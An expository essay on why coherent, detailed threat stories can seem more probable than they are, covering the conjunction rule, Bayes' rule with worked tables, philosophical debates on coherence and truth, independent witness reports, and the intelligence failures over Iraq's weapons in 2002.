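# When a Coherent Story Makes a Mistaken Threat Look Real

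## The problem and its basic terms

Governments, companies and other organisations often have to decide whether to spend money to guard against a harm that has not happened, such as an epidemic, a flood or an act of sabotage. A planner is any person or organisation that makes such a decision, and a mitigation, or precaution, is any measure a planner takes to prevent or reduce the harm. Planners seldom have a reliable figure for how probable the harm is, and often they have a story instead. A threat story is an account of how a harm could come about, with actors, motives and causally connected events. A scenario is a threat story written for planning.

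Narrative coherence is the degree to which the parts of a story are consistent, complete and causally connected. People find a coherent story about a threat easier to believe than a patchy one. But each added detail must also be true, so adding detail can lower the probability that the whole story is true and can never raise it. A planner who overlooks this may become overconfident, meaning surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants, and may accept a mistaken threat, which is one that does not exist or is far less probable than the planner believes. The suspicion is that planners make this error, and act on it, often enough to pay for unnecessary precautions.

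### The suspected chain of error

The error, if it happens, runs through five steps.

1. Someone presents a threat to the planner as a story.
2. The story holds together.
3. The planner takes the story's coherence for probability.
4. The inflated probability crosses the action threshold, which is the probability of harm above which a given precaution is worth its cost.
5. Resources go to a harm that was absent or very unlikely.

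In an invented example, a water company hears a detailed account of how a dismissed employee could poison one of its reservoirs. He has a grievance, never returned his keys, knows when the night shift changes, and has a cousin who works at a chemical supplier. A consultant proposes a measure that costs $2 million a year and would prevent 80% of a $500 million loss.

The premise has some basis, though. A bulletin from WaterISAC (2025), which circulates security information to American water utilities, lists the case of a former employee sentenced for tampering with a utility's water supply. A 2002 American statute also required every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its vulnerability to terrorist attack and other intentional acts, as Silva (2006) explains in *Modeling Threat Assessments of Water Supply Systems Using Markov Latent Effects Methodology*.

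Each of the five steps can fail separately. First, the threat might reach the company as a line in a table of likelihoods, with no story, or the story might arrive for some purpose other than judging probability. The US government's terrorism insurance programme has sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb carrying 15,000 curies of caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with the wind blowing from the southwest. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic risks from advanced AI, opens with this text and points out that the programme mainly asks insurers for estimated losses. An insurer can answer without saying how probable the bomb is.

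A story can also fail when someone checks it. The dismissed man's keys, for example, may open only the office. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), which describes a program that generates scenarios, gives an example based on the oil company Shell's 1972 planning exercise. If the oil exporters' cartel breaks up while its embargo stays in force, the story contradicts itself, because only a united cartel could enforce the embargo.

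The third step is psychological, and it is the hardest to settle by reasoning alone. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text on intelligence analysis, explains why the step is tempting. When an event seems unique, past history seems irrelevant, so people construct stories that lead from the present to the event and judge its likelihood partly by how plausible those stories are. People don't have to do this. Carpenter and colleagues describe insurance underwriters who read a vivid catastrophe sceptically and give it a low frequency, but this is an assumption in a mathematical model, not an observation of real underwriters. A low rating can also be a mistake, so breaking the chain at step 3 cannot be the only aim. Before the attacks of September 2001, as Montgomery and Nelson (2020) recall in *The Rise of the Futurists*, American agencies had warnings about aircraft as weapons and did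 not act on them because they "found the plot highly unlikely".

At the fourth step, the size of the inflation matters. Suppose the story raises the water company's estimate from one in ten million a year to one in a million. This tenfold error makes no difference, because both figures are far too low to justify spending 2 million dollars a year. The error would also make no difference if the true probability were already above the threshold, because the company should have bought the measure anyway. Finally, the board may have no money, the measure may be worth its cost because it stops ordinary vandals, or the dismissed employee may really be on his way to the reservoir.

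Planners can also reach step 5 for reasons that have little to do with coherence, such as fear or policy. Montgomery and Nelson report that people who hear a frightening scenario tend to confuse being vulnerable to a harm with being likely to suffer it. They also connect American vigilance over Iraq's weapons programmes with the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treat a threat as a certainty if there is a 1% chance that it is real. A planner who follows that doctrine may have judged the probability correctly but set a very low threshold for acting. So even when a wasteful precaution has a good story behind it, the story may not have caused the waste.

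An unnecessary mitigation is a measure that was not worth its cost on the evidence available when the planner chose it. If the reservoir stays clean for thirty years, that alone does not mean the company wasted its 2 million dollars a year, just as fire insurance is not wasted merely because the house never burns down.

### Probability, base rates and Bayes' rule

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely a claim is. It can come from counting, as with dice, or express a degree of belief about something that will happen once or not at all, such as the poisoning of a particular reservoir. The same rules hold in both cases. One of them is the conjunction rule, which *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes as perhaps the simplest and most basic law of probability. A conjunction is a claim that several things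 are all true, and it is never more probable than any one of them. "A dismissed employee poisons the reservoir to take revenge on his manager" cannot be more probable than "someone poisons the reservoir", since every case of the first is also a case of the second.

Plausibility is something else: the judgement that a story could happen and makes sense. Scenario planners keep the two apart on purpose. In their usage, as Abdelwahed and colleagues summarise it, a plausible scenario is one that can happen, with no implication that it is likely, and plausibility does not rank the scenarios in a set. The output of *Polyscene* is a fair illustration. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, the program generated eight conflict scenarios, all of which had passed the same tests. They contained five different wars. Three of the five broke out by 1 January 2026, if one counts short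 exchanges of strikes as wars, and the other two, Iran against Ukraine and Russia against the United States, did not. (Abdelwahed and colleagues made the comparison afterwards and offer it as an illustration, so it says little about how well the program would forecast.)

A base rate is how often events of a given kind occur, before anyone considers the details of the present case. For threats to water supplies, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2019) offers utilities rough baseline values for the likelihood of various malevolent acts. It presents them as a starting point and warns against using them as a threat analysis of any specific system. In 2021 the agency raised its default likelihood for cyberattacks on business and control systems to 1.0, and EPA's *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024) replaced most single figures with order-of-magnitude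 ranges. Even a base rate that is accurate only to within a factor of ten is useful, because a story alone gives no indication of how often such events occur.

To combine the base rate with the details of its own case, the company needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose, again with invented figures, that water companies have dismissed 10,000 employees and that 10 of them went on to plan sabotage, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that 8 of the 10 saboteurs kept their keys, and that 500 of the harmless employees kept theirs too, mostly because they forgot to return them.

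| | Planned sabotage | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the keys | 8 | 500 | 508 |
| Returned the keys | 2 | 9,490 | 9,492 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The company now learns that its former employee kept his keys. He is therefore one of 508 people who did, 8 of whom are saboteurs, so the probability that he is a saboteur is about 1.6%. Keeping the keys is about sixteen times as common among saboteurs as among everyone else, so learning that he kept them raises the probability roughly sixteenfold. It is still low because it started at about 0.1%.

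Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. In the notation of *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, where H is a hypothesis and D the data that bear on it,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here H is "he is planning sabotage" and D is "he kept his keys". P(H), the base rate, is 0.001. P(D|H), the likelihood, is the share of saboteurs who kept their keys, 0.8. P(D) is the share of all dismissed employees who kept them, 508 in 10,000 or 0.0508. Multiplying P(H) by P(D|H) and dividing by P(D) again gives 0.016, the probability that he is planning sabotage given that he kept his keys.

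It is easy to confuse the 80% probability that a saboteur keeps his keys with the 1.6% probability that a man who keeps his keys is a saboteur. Someone who listens to the story of the dismissed employee hears how naturally the keys fit a plan of revenge, which relates to the 80% figure. The story doesn't mention the 500 forgetful people. This is one way step 3 could happen to a careful person who has not invented or exaggerated anything.

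Medical screening is the standard example of the same arithmetic. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents a problem in which 1,030 women have a positive mammogram and 80 of them, about 7.8%, have breast cancer. The other 950 received a false alarm, which is a warning that someone gives or accepts when the threat it reports is absent.

People solve such problems more often when the numbers are given as counts of cases, but most still get them wrong. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers gave the correct Bayesian answer 19.7% of the time when the problem used percentages and 38.8% of the time when it used counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis with lower success rates, 4% for probabilities and 24% for counts. In the paper's own experiment, many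 participants converted the counts back into probabilities before calculating. All these problems supplied every number, whereas the water company would have to work out for itself that there were 500 forgetful people.

### Where the idea comes from

The observation that detail can make a story look more probable goes back at least to the 1970s. Its best-known statement is in a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which mainly reports experiments on the conjunction rule but discusses scenarios towards the end. They write that an attorney who fills in guesses about unknown facts, such as the motive, may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although the guesses can only lower its probability. Similarly, a political analyst can make a scenario more appealing, but not more probable, by adding plausible causes and representative consequences.

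Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible, and setting bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probability. They also remarked in passing that the plausibility of scenarios influences significant decisions. This remark covers steps 4 and 5 of the chain, but their experiments measured people's judgments and did not ask participants to spend a budget.

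The essay *Burdensome Details* later brought the idea to a wider public. It explains the effect as averaging, in which a plausible detail makes up for an implausible one, though Tversky and Kahneman had already found cases that averaging could not explain. In 2020, Montgomery and Nelson applied the warning to security policy. American officials were increasingly commissioning fictional scenarios about AI and other new technologies, and Montgomery and Nelson argued that such scenarios seem more likely the more events they contain. One of their examples is President Clinton, who increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. We can't tell from this anecdote whether he was moved by the novel's coherence or its horror, or whether he would have spent the money anyway.

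In 2025 Carpenter and colleagues proposed that teams of writers produce detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that underwriters then estimate how probable and costly each one is. This led them to ask what happens if "a social planner, regulator or insurer dramatically overestimates" a catastrophe. They define a "red line event" as one whose expected value would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay the adoption of AI. This definition sets an action threshold, and they work out the conditions under which an inflated estimate would cross it by mistake. They call the analysis, which is entirely algebraic, a first cut, and they include no case of a regulator who was actually misled.

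## A coherent story is not a probable one

A story can become more coherent and less probable at the same time, so a planner who mistakes coherence for probability can come to harm. This is partly because of what coherence is and partly because of arithmetic.

### What makes a story hold together

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story and choose the verdict that fits it best. In their account, five criteria determine how readily people accept such a story and how confident they are in it. The table applies these criteria to the water company's story about its dismissed employee.

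| Criterion | Meaning | In the reservoir story |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The story accounts for the evidence | It explains why the man kept his keys |
| Consistency | No part contradicts another part or the known facts | He was not abroad on the night in question |
| Completeness | The story has all its expected parts: a cause, a goal, an action and a result | The dismissal leads to a grudge, the grudge to a plan, and the plan to poisoned water |
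| Plausibility | The events fit what the listener knows about how the world works | People do sometimes take revenge on employers |
| Uniqueness | No rival story does as well | Nobody has offered a better explanation of the keys |

Pennington and Hastie treat consistency, completeness and plausibility as the components of coherence. For threats, it is clearer to treat plausibility separately, because a judgement about how the world works may already draw on how often things happen. Narrative coherence then consists of consistency, completeness and causal connections between the parts, all of which a fairy tale can have.

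Uniqueness may protect a listener less than it should. Applying it means looking for rival stories, but the main rival to a threat story is usually that nothing is going on, which makes a poor story. "He forgot to return his keys" has no goal, plan or consequence, so it does badly on completeness, even though harmless key-keepers outnumber saboteurs by about sixty to one in the invented figures for the water company.

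Abdelwahed and colleagues had to state their criteria exactly enough for a computer to apply them. In their program, Polyscene, a story is a sequence of events. Some events are actions by an actor, such as a country or a company, and others are "happenings", which no actor performs. A story counts as plausible if each event is possible at the moment it occurs and the sequence meets four conditions:

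- Every action serves its actor. It brings about something the actor wants, answers an action aimed at the actor, or starts a causal chain that ends in one of these.
- Every actor's action after the first depends on an earlier event, answers one or undoes one.
- No actor acts from a situation that the story has already passed through, so the story never goes round in a circle.
- Every happening leads to a later action by some actor.

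In their version of Shell's exercise, war breaks out between Israel and Egypt, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil cartel responds with an embargo. Each event makes the next one possible, the United States wants its ally resupplied, and the cartel wants an embargo, so the story counts as coherent.

This definition doesn't involve probability. Abdelwahed and colleagues contrast their program with IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, which gives each event a score based on estimates of how likely it is. Their notion of plausibility is close to narrative coherence, but it also requires each event to be possible.

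Their conditions even exclude some stories that could easily happen. The program accepts a story in which the cartel splits and the importing country's economy grows. It rejects the same story with a war added at the start, because nothing follows from the war. Yet real wars often make no difference to a particular oil importer.

Motives matter in a similar way. The program would have rejected the embargo story for lack of a motive if the analyst had not told it that the cartel wanted an embargo. A real motive makes an act more likely, but the program can't distinguish a motive the analyst has documented from one the analyst has only supposed.

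### Consistency, vividness and the other meaning of "coherent"

*On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* treats logical consistency as necessary but not sufficient for coherence. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* repeats an example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour that shows why. "This chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday" can all be true together but are unrelated, whereas "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" support one another.

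BonJour proposed that a set of beliefs becomes more coherent as the connections between them increase in number and strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that a larger set has room for more connections, so it will tend to count as more coherent just because of its size. Three events can form 3 pairs, and six can form 15. One remedy is to divide the number of connections by the number of beliefs. Without a correction like this, anyone who judges threat stories by their connections will tend to favour long ones.

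Vividness is how easily and sharply people can picture an event. In the insurers' scenario of a car bomb in Atlanta, the street corner and the wind direction make the explosion easy to picture, but they don't explain why anyone would set it off. A dull account of a lapsed maintenance contract and a corroded valve may be coherent but leave no picture in the mind. Tversky and Kahneman similarly distinguish how easily people imagine or recall an event from how well it matches their idea of a person or situation, and they argue that both can distort judgements of probability. Many threat stories are both vivid and coherent, so it is hard to tell afterwards which quality persuaded the planner.

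Statisticians and philosophers also use "coherent" for a set of probability judgements that obeys the axioms of probability. Skyrms's *Coherence* illustrates a violation with a bookmaker who trades contracts on a horse race. A contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins costs one ounce, and so does the same contract on Molly. A contract that pays a pound if either horse wins costs four ounces. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces and sell the bookmaker the combined one for four. The customer keeps two ounces whatever happens, because if either horse wins, the pound he collects covers the pound he owes, and if neither wins, nobody owes anything.

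A planner who thinks the revenge story is more probable than poisoning of any kind can be exploited in the same way. So a preference for coherent stories can produce probabilities that are incoherent in the statistician's sense.

### Why added detail lowers the probability

The proof of the conjunction rule takes only a few lines. Let A be "someone poisons the reservoir" and B "a dismissed employee is responsible". Whenever A is true, B is either true or false, and it can't be both. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can come out, so

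P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). No probability is negative, so P(A and B) cannot be greater than P(A), and by the same reasoning it cannot be greater than P(B). Adding B leaves the probability unchanged only if P(A and not B) is zero, which means the new detail was already certain given the rest of the story.

The rule holds whether or not A and B are related. Tversky and Kahneman add that it also holds in several alternatives to standard probability theory, including belief functions and possibility theory. A planner who doubts that one-off events have ordinary probabilities would therefore still have to follow the rule when using one of those systems.

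How far the probability falls depends on how strongly the earlier parts of the story support each new one. For six steps,

P(all six) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 6, given steps 1 to 5).

Suppose the water company knows that its former employee intends to poison the reservoir, and suppose each remaining step is 80% likely given the ones before it.

| Step | Probability that the story is true up to this point |
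|---|---|
| He obtains enough poison | 80% |
| He gets onto the site | 64% |
| He reaches the water unseen | 51% |
| He releases the poison before anyone stops him | 41% |
| Enough of it survives dilution and treatment | 33% |
| Customers drink the water before the company notices | 26% |

Each step is likely once the earlier ones have happened, but the plot still fails about three times in four. The calculation also assumes the most doubtful part of the story, that the man intends sabotage. If the company knows only that he kept his keys, the probability that he is a saboteur is about 1.6%, and the probability of the whole story is about 0.4%.

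Coherence can make a story more probable, because causal connections can raise the conditional probabilities. A man with a key is more likely to get onto the site than a man without one. Six unrelated events, each with a 20% chance, would all happen about once in 16,000 times. If the events lead to one another, so that the first has a 20% chance and each of the others becomes 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 6.6%. A well-connected story can therefore be much more probable than an arbitrary list of equally uncommon events, although it can't be more probable than its least probable part.

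### Many stories can lead to the same harm

The company can't dismiss the threat of poisoned water just because one detailed story about it is improbable. The conjunction rule compares a story with its own parts, and the water could be poisoned even if this story is false. A contractor might do it, or a stranger who climbs the fence, or a current employee.

Suppose there are twenty such routes, no two of which can happen in the same year, and each has a probability of 0.05% a year. Since they exclude one another, their probabilities add up:

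20 × 0.05% = 1%.

The water company's $2 million measure would prevent $400 million of damage, so it is worth buying if the yearly probability of poisoning is above 0.5%. The twenty routes together have a probability of about 1%, though no single route comes near 0.5%. If an investigator proves that the fired employee is harmless, the other nineteen routes still total about 0.95%, and the measure is still worth buying. Dismissing the threat because that one story was refuted is therefore a mistake, the opposite of believing the story because it is coherent.

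The sum doesn't depend much on the assumption that the routes exclude one another. If they were independent, so that two could happen in the same year, the probability of at least one would be 0.995%. But the routes do have to be distinct. "A dismissed employee poisons the reservoir" and "a man with a key poisons the reservoir" overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some cases twice. The measure also has to work against all the routes, and new locks might stop a former employee but not a current one. The twenty routes are only the ones somebody thought of, so if the individual estimates are right, the total probability is at least their sum.

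In Abdelwahed and colleagues' exercise on shipping routes, Polyscene started from the situation on 1 January 2021 and produced a scenario in which an obstruction blocks the Suez Canal, shipping lines divert around the Cape of Good Hope, and the authorities then clear the canal. The scenario ends with the canal open and the lines still diverted. This outcome occurred from December 2023, but because of attacks on ships in the Red Sea. An analyst who had shown that a blockage was very unlikely would have been right about the story and could still have been surprised by the diversion. Polyscene prints only one story for each outcome, so a reader can easily overlook other chains of events that lead to the same outcome.

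### Klein and Warfield's argument

In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence is not a guide to whether beliefs are true. Their argument challenges coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. If coherence is to justify beliefs, it ought to be some guide to their truth.

*On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks, 1995) quotes their example. A detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. Dunnit had a motive, and several credible witnesses say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. This removes the conflict and makes the detective's beliefs more coherent.

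Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. If coherence leads to truth, a more coherent set of beliefs must be more likely to contain only true beliefs.
2. A new belief can make a set more coherent, as the belief in the twin does.
3. A new belief that the others do not already guarantee makes it less likely that every belief in the set is true.
4. So a set can become more coherent and, at the same time, less likely to be entirely true.
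5. So coherence by itself does not lead to truth.

The third step is the conjunction rule. Merricks accepts that Klein and Warfield have proved the fourth step, but he rejects the first because he thinks it sets the wrong test.

The dispute is easier to follow with an invented set of 100 cases, each with the same evidence the detective has before she learns about the twin.

| | Dunnit guilty | Dunnit innocent | Total |
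|---|---|---|---|
| The witness saw a twin | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| The witness did not see a twin | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The probability that Dunnit is guilty is 40%, but the probability that he is guilty and the witness saw a twin is 16%. Klein and Warfield describe this drop in probability.

Merricks replies that we should ask about particular beliefs instead of the whole set. He argues that people want true beliefs, which is different from wanting a set with no false beliefs. The best way to avoid all error is to believe almost nothing. In the example, the belief that matters is that Dunnit is guilty. Once the detective establishes that the witness saw a twin, only the top row of the table applies, and the probability of guilt rises from 40% to 80%.

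The philosophers Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson made a different objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: when we compare two sets of beliefs, we should take into account the evidence that came with each. Suppose the detective's inquiries make it 90% probable that the witness saw a twin, and don't otherwise affect the probability that Dunnit is guilty. The probability that Dunnit is guilty and the witness saw a twin is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The larger set is now more probable than the smaller one was before the inquiries.

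Tomoji Shogenji, another philosopher, argued in 1999 that the comparison is unfair if the beliefs differ in how probable they are individually. Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive*, sets out his reasoning. Shogenji measures the coherence of two claims by how much one raises the probability of the other:

C(A, B) = P(A|B) / P(A).

In the Dunnit example, the twin raises the probability of guilt from 40% to 80%, so the coherence of the two claims is 2. Shogenji calls the product of their separate probabilities their total individual strength, which here is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. The probability that both claims are true is coherence times strength, or 0.16. So if two sets of claims have the same strength, the more coherent set is more probable.

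Even when two sets contain the same number of beliefs, the more coherent set can be less probable. Olsson compares two statements that are true by logic alone with two statements that are equivalent to each other and each have a probability of one in ten. The second pair has a coherence of 10, compared with 1 for the first, but it has only a 10% chance of being true, while the first is certain.

Olsson doesn't think Shogenji's reply succeeds either. He objects that Shogenji's result leaves out the fact that somebody holds the beliefs, which may affect how likely they are to be true. He also objects to holding strength fixed when it is part of Shogenji's own formula for coherence. Giving all the patients the same diet, he says, makes sense in a trial of a blood-pressure drug, but not in a trial of a whole way of life, which includes diet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,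 Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and Olsson separately, later proved that greater coherence doesn't guarantee a higher probability of truth on any informative measure, even when other things are equal and the sources are independent and each somewhat credible. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest a looser connection, since higher coherence usually came with higher probability on almost all the established measures.

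Shogenji's condition is that the stories being compared have equal total strength. A story and a more detailed version of it can never meet this condition, because adding an uncertain detail multiplies the total strength by a number smaller than one. His reply therefore doesn't help a planner defend the longer version. It could help a planner compare two rival stories whose parts are equally probable when taken one by one, because the better-connected story is then more probable.

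Merricks's reply is more useful because a water company needs to know whether someone will poison the reservoir, not whether every detail of the story is true. But his reply depends on the detective having found evidence of the twin. If she had only thought of a twin to resolve the conflict, the probability of guilt would still be 40%. The same goes for the cousin who works at a chemical supplier. Finding his name on the supplier's staff list may justify a higher estimate of the threat. But the estimate shouldn't change if the consultant added him because the poison had to come from somewhere, even though he improves the story.

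An invented story should raise the company's estimate only if it describes a route that the estimate left out. The estimate should then rise by the probability of that route, even though nobody has found new evidence. In the example of the twenty routes, the increase would be 0.05 percentage points.

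## When matching reports are evidence of a threat

Suppose three people who have never met each tell the water company that its former employee means to poison the reservoir. The match between their accounts needs an explanation, and the best one may be that the accounts are true. A consultant who makes a threat story fit together by adding a cousin at a chemical supplier, by contrast, has not found anything out. Matching reports from separate sources are the strongest case for trusting coherence, but only if each source has some credibility of its own and the sources have not influenced one another. American intelligence agencies judged both points badly when they assessed Iraq's weapons in 2002.

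### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis used the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story to argue that matching reports can be evidence. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he grants that each report may confirm the story only slightly, and that the story may have been improbable initially. But truthful witnesses would agree because they are describing the same events, while false witnesses could have told any of a very large number of stories, so it would be a remarkable accident if several of them told the same one. Lewis compares this accident to drawing marbles from a huge collection and getting the only white one every time.

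Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, imagines a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, each with a 10% probability of being the criminal. Suppose, for illustration, that each witness names the criminal half the time and otherwise names an innocent suspect at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability of his guilt to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. With a hundred suspects, his probability starts at 1%, but two witnesses who name him raise it to 99%.

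Agreement on a specific claim is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on a vague one. This is consistent with the conjunction rule. Each added detail makes a story less probable before anyone reports it, but it also makes mistaken people less likely to arrive at the same story by chance.

The result depends on mistaken witnesses spreading their guesses across different suspects. Suppose Smith has a criminal record and, when he is innocent, every mistaken witness names him. Witnesses then name Smith half the time whether or not he is guilty, so the probability that he is guilty stays at 10% no matter how many name him.

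### What one, two and three reports are worth

Suppose a certain kind of threat is real in 1% of the cases that planners consider. A source reports it in 80% of the cases where it is real and in 10% of the cases where it is not. Out of 100,000 cases, 1,000 are real and 99,000 are not.

| Who reports the threat | Real cases | Cases with no threat | Probability that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
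| One source | 800 | 9,900 | 7% |
| Two independent sources | 640 | 990 | 39% |
| Three independent sources | 512 | 99 | 84% |
| One source and two others who copy it | 800 | 9,900 | 7% |

Each independent report keeps 80% of the remaining real cases but only 10% of the remaining false ones. It therefore multiplies the odds, meaning the ratio of real cases to false ones, by eight. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after n independent reports they are

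(1/99) × 8ⁿ.

A source who merely repeats another does not help rule out cases where the report is false, because he repeats the errors along with the truths. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) credits the philosopher Alvin Goldman with a proof of this. Lewis had already remarked that it would be absurd if such repetition counted as evidence, because liars could then make a story more likely to be true by agreeing to tell it.

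Most real sources fall somewhere between copying and independence. If the second source copies the first in half of cases and otherwise reports independently, two matching reports give about a 12% probability that the threat is real. Even copying in one case in twenty lowers the probability to 31%, from 39% with full independence. Olsson makes the same point, without figures, that a little influence between sources weakens the effect of their agreement but does not cancel it.

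Independence here doesn't mean that the reports are unrelated. In the example, a source reports the threat in 10.7% of all cases, but in 15.2% of the cases where another source has already reported it, because the earlier report makes the threat more likely. The condition is that once we know whether the threat is real, one report tells us nothing more about whether the other will come. If A is "the threat is real" and E₁ and E₂ are the two reports, then

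P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).

Olsson explains that reports meet this condition when only the facts they report influence them directly. They fail it if the sources have talked to each other or read the same newspaper article. He applies the same idea to reports that fit together without matching, such as Helen's report that Robert has a gun and Peter's report that Robert is a professional criminal. If we already know that Robert is a criminal, learning that he has a gun should not change how strongly we expect Peter to call him one.

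The sources also need some credibility of their own. If a source reports the threat in 10% of cases whether or not it is real, the report doesn't change the odds. The probability stays at 1% however many such sources agree. Lewis accepted this, but Laurence BonJour, whose account of coherence appeared earlier, argued that independent agreement could create credibility where there had been none. Olsson's paper contains a proof that Lewis was right, given the usual definitions of independence and of a worthless report.

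According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche reads BonJour differently, as saying only that each report on its own leaves the claim as likely to be false as true. The first witness against Smith fits that description. His report raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, so he has the kind of credibility that Lewis required, even though 50% may sound like no evidence. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof in 1997, now rejects the standard definitions and has shown that BonJour's claim is at least possible under other definitions, though these have not replaced the standard ones.

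### Why coherence alone cannot rank two sets of reports

No coherence score can rank every set of reports so that planners should always believe the highest-scoring set. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) show why with a worked example in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. They measure reliability as one minus the ratio of the false-report rate to the true-report rate. For the sources above, this is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 0.875.

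They compare two sets of three claims, where each claim has its own independent and equally reliable source. The upper rows of the table give the probabilities before any source reports, and the last two give the probability that all three claims are true after all three sources report.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
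| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports with reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports with reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

When sources are very reliable, two are unlikely to be wrong at once, so the main danger is a single error. Set B does better here because it is less likely to contain exactly one false claim. With less reliable sources, two errors at once become a serious possibility, which counts against set B because two of its claims are false 70% of the time.

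A coherence score depends only on the claims and their probabilities, so it doesn't change when the sources become less reliable. A score that favours set A is wrong when the sources are reliable, and one that favours set B is wrong when they are unreliable. Olsson reached a similar conclusion in *Against Coherence* (2005) with a simpler case, in which two witnesses say the same thing and nobody is sure how reliable they are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he showed that for any informative measure, one can choose a probability that the witnesses are reliable so that the more coherent case is less probable.

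The impossibility results do not affect the rise from 7% to 84%, because that calculation used the sources' error rates and the results concern judgments made without them. A planner with dossiers on two different threats cannot tell which to believe just by comparing how coherent they are, and also needs to know how often such sources are wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how to respond. Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that, of any two sets, one must be at least as coherent as the other. Ted Poston has defended Paul Thagard's different idea of coherence, which is based on how well claims explain one another. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021), Poston examines the results with Thagard's computer model and argues that BonJour's view fails only within the probabilistic framework. However, Thagard's method sorts claims into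 those to accept and those to reject, so it doesn't give a planner with an action threshold the probability they need.

Lydia McGrew's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, is closer to what planners need. She asks whether the evidence as a whole makes a particular hypothesis more probable, rather than how well the contents of the reports fit together. For the water company, the hypothesis would be that somebody is about to poison the reservoir.

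### The estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also believed that it had resumed making chemical weapons. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, investigators from the Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles, and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991.

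President Bush set up the WMD Commission in February 2004 to examine the failure, chaired by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman. The Arms Control Association reports that the commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, traces the main claims back to their sources, so readers can ask which of the agreeing reports were independent.

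The claim about biological weapons depended largely on the belief that Iraq made them in mobile laboratories. The story behind this belief was coherent. According to this story, Iraq made its production mobile in 1995 to evade the United Nations inspectors who were searching its fixed sites. Four people had given American intelligence similar accounts.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What happened to them |
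|---|---|---|
| "Curveball", an Iraqi chemical engineer | About 100 | The CIA withdrew them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own account in October 2003 |
| A man whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, brought forward | 1 | The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report |
| A fourth source | 1 | The commission counts him among the sources who "proved problematic" but gives few details |

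The agencies attributed the claim to multiple sources. This was true, but a hundred reports from one man still count as only one source. The WMD Commission noticed the same problem in the President's daily briefing, where repeated items on a topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from one source. Some intelligence officers were misled too. The head of the CIA division that dealt with Curveball's foreign handlers heard in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence.

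The man from the exile group should not have counted, because the DIA had already discredited him. His report came back into use in July 2002 because it was still in the files. The remaining three sources, Curveball, the other asylum seeker and the fourth source, were separate people, so their reports may have been independent. In October 2002, the other asylum seeker had not yet changed his account. Three independent sources as good as those in the invented example would have justified a probability of 84%, even if the probability had started at 1%.

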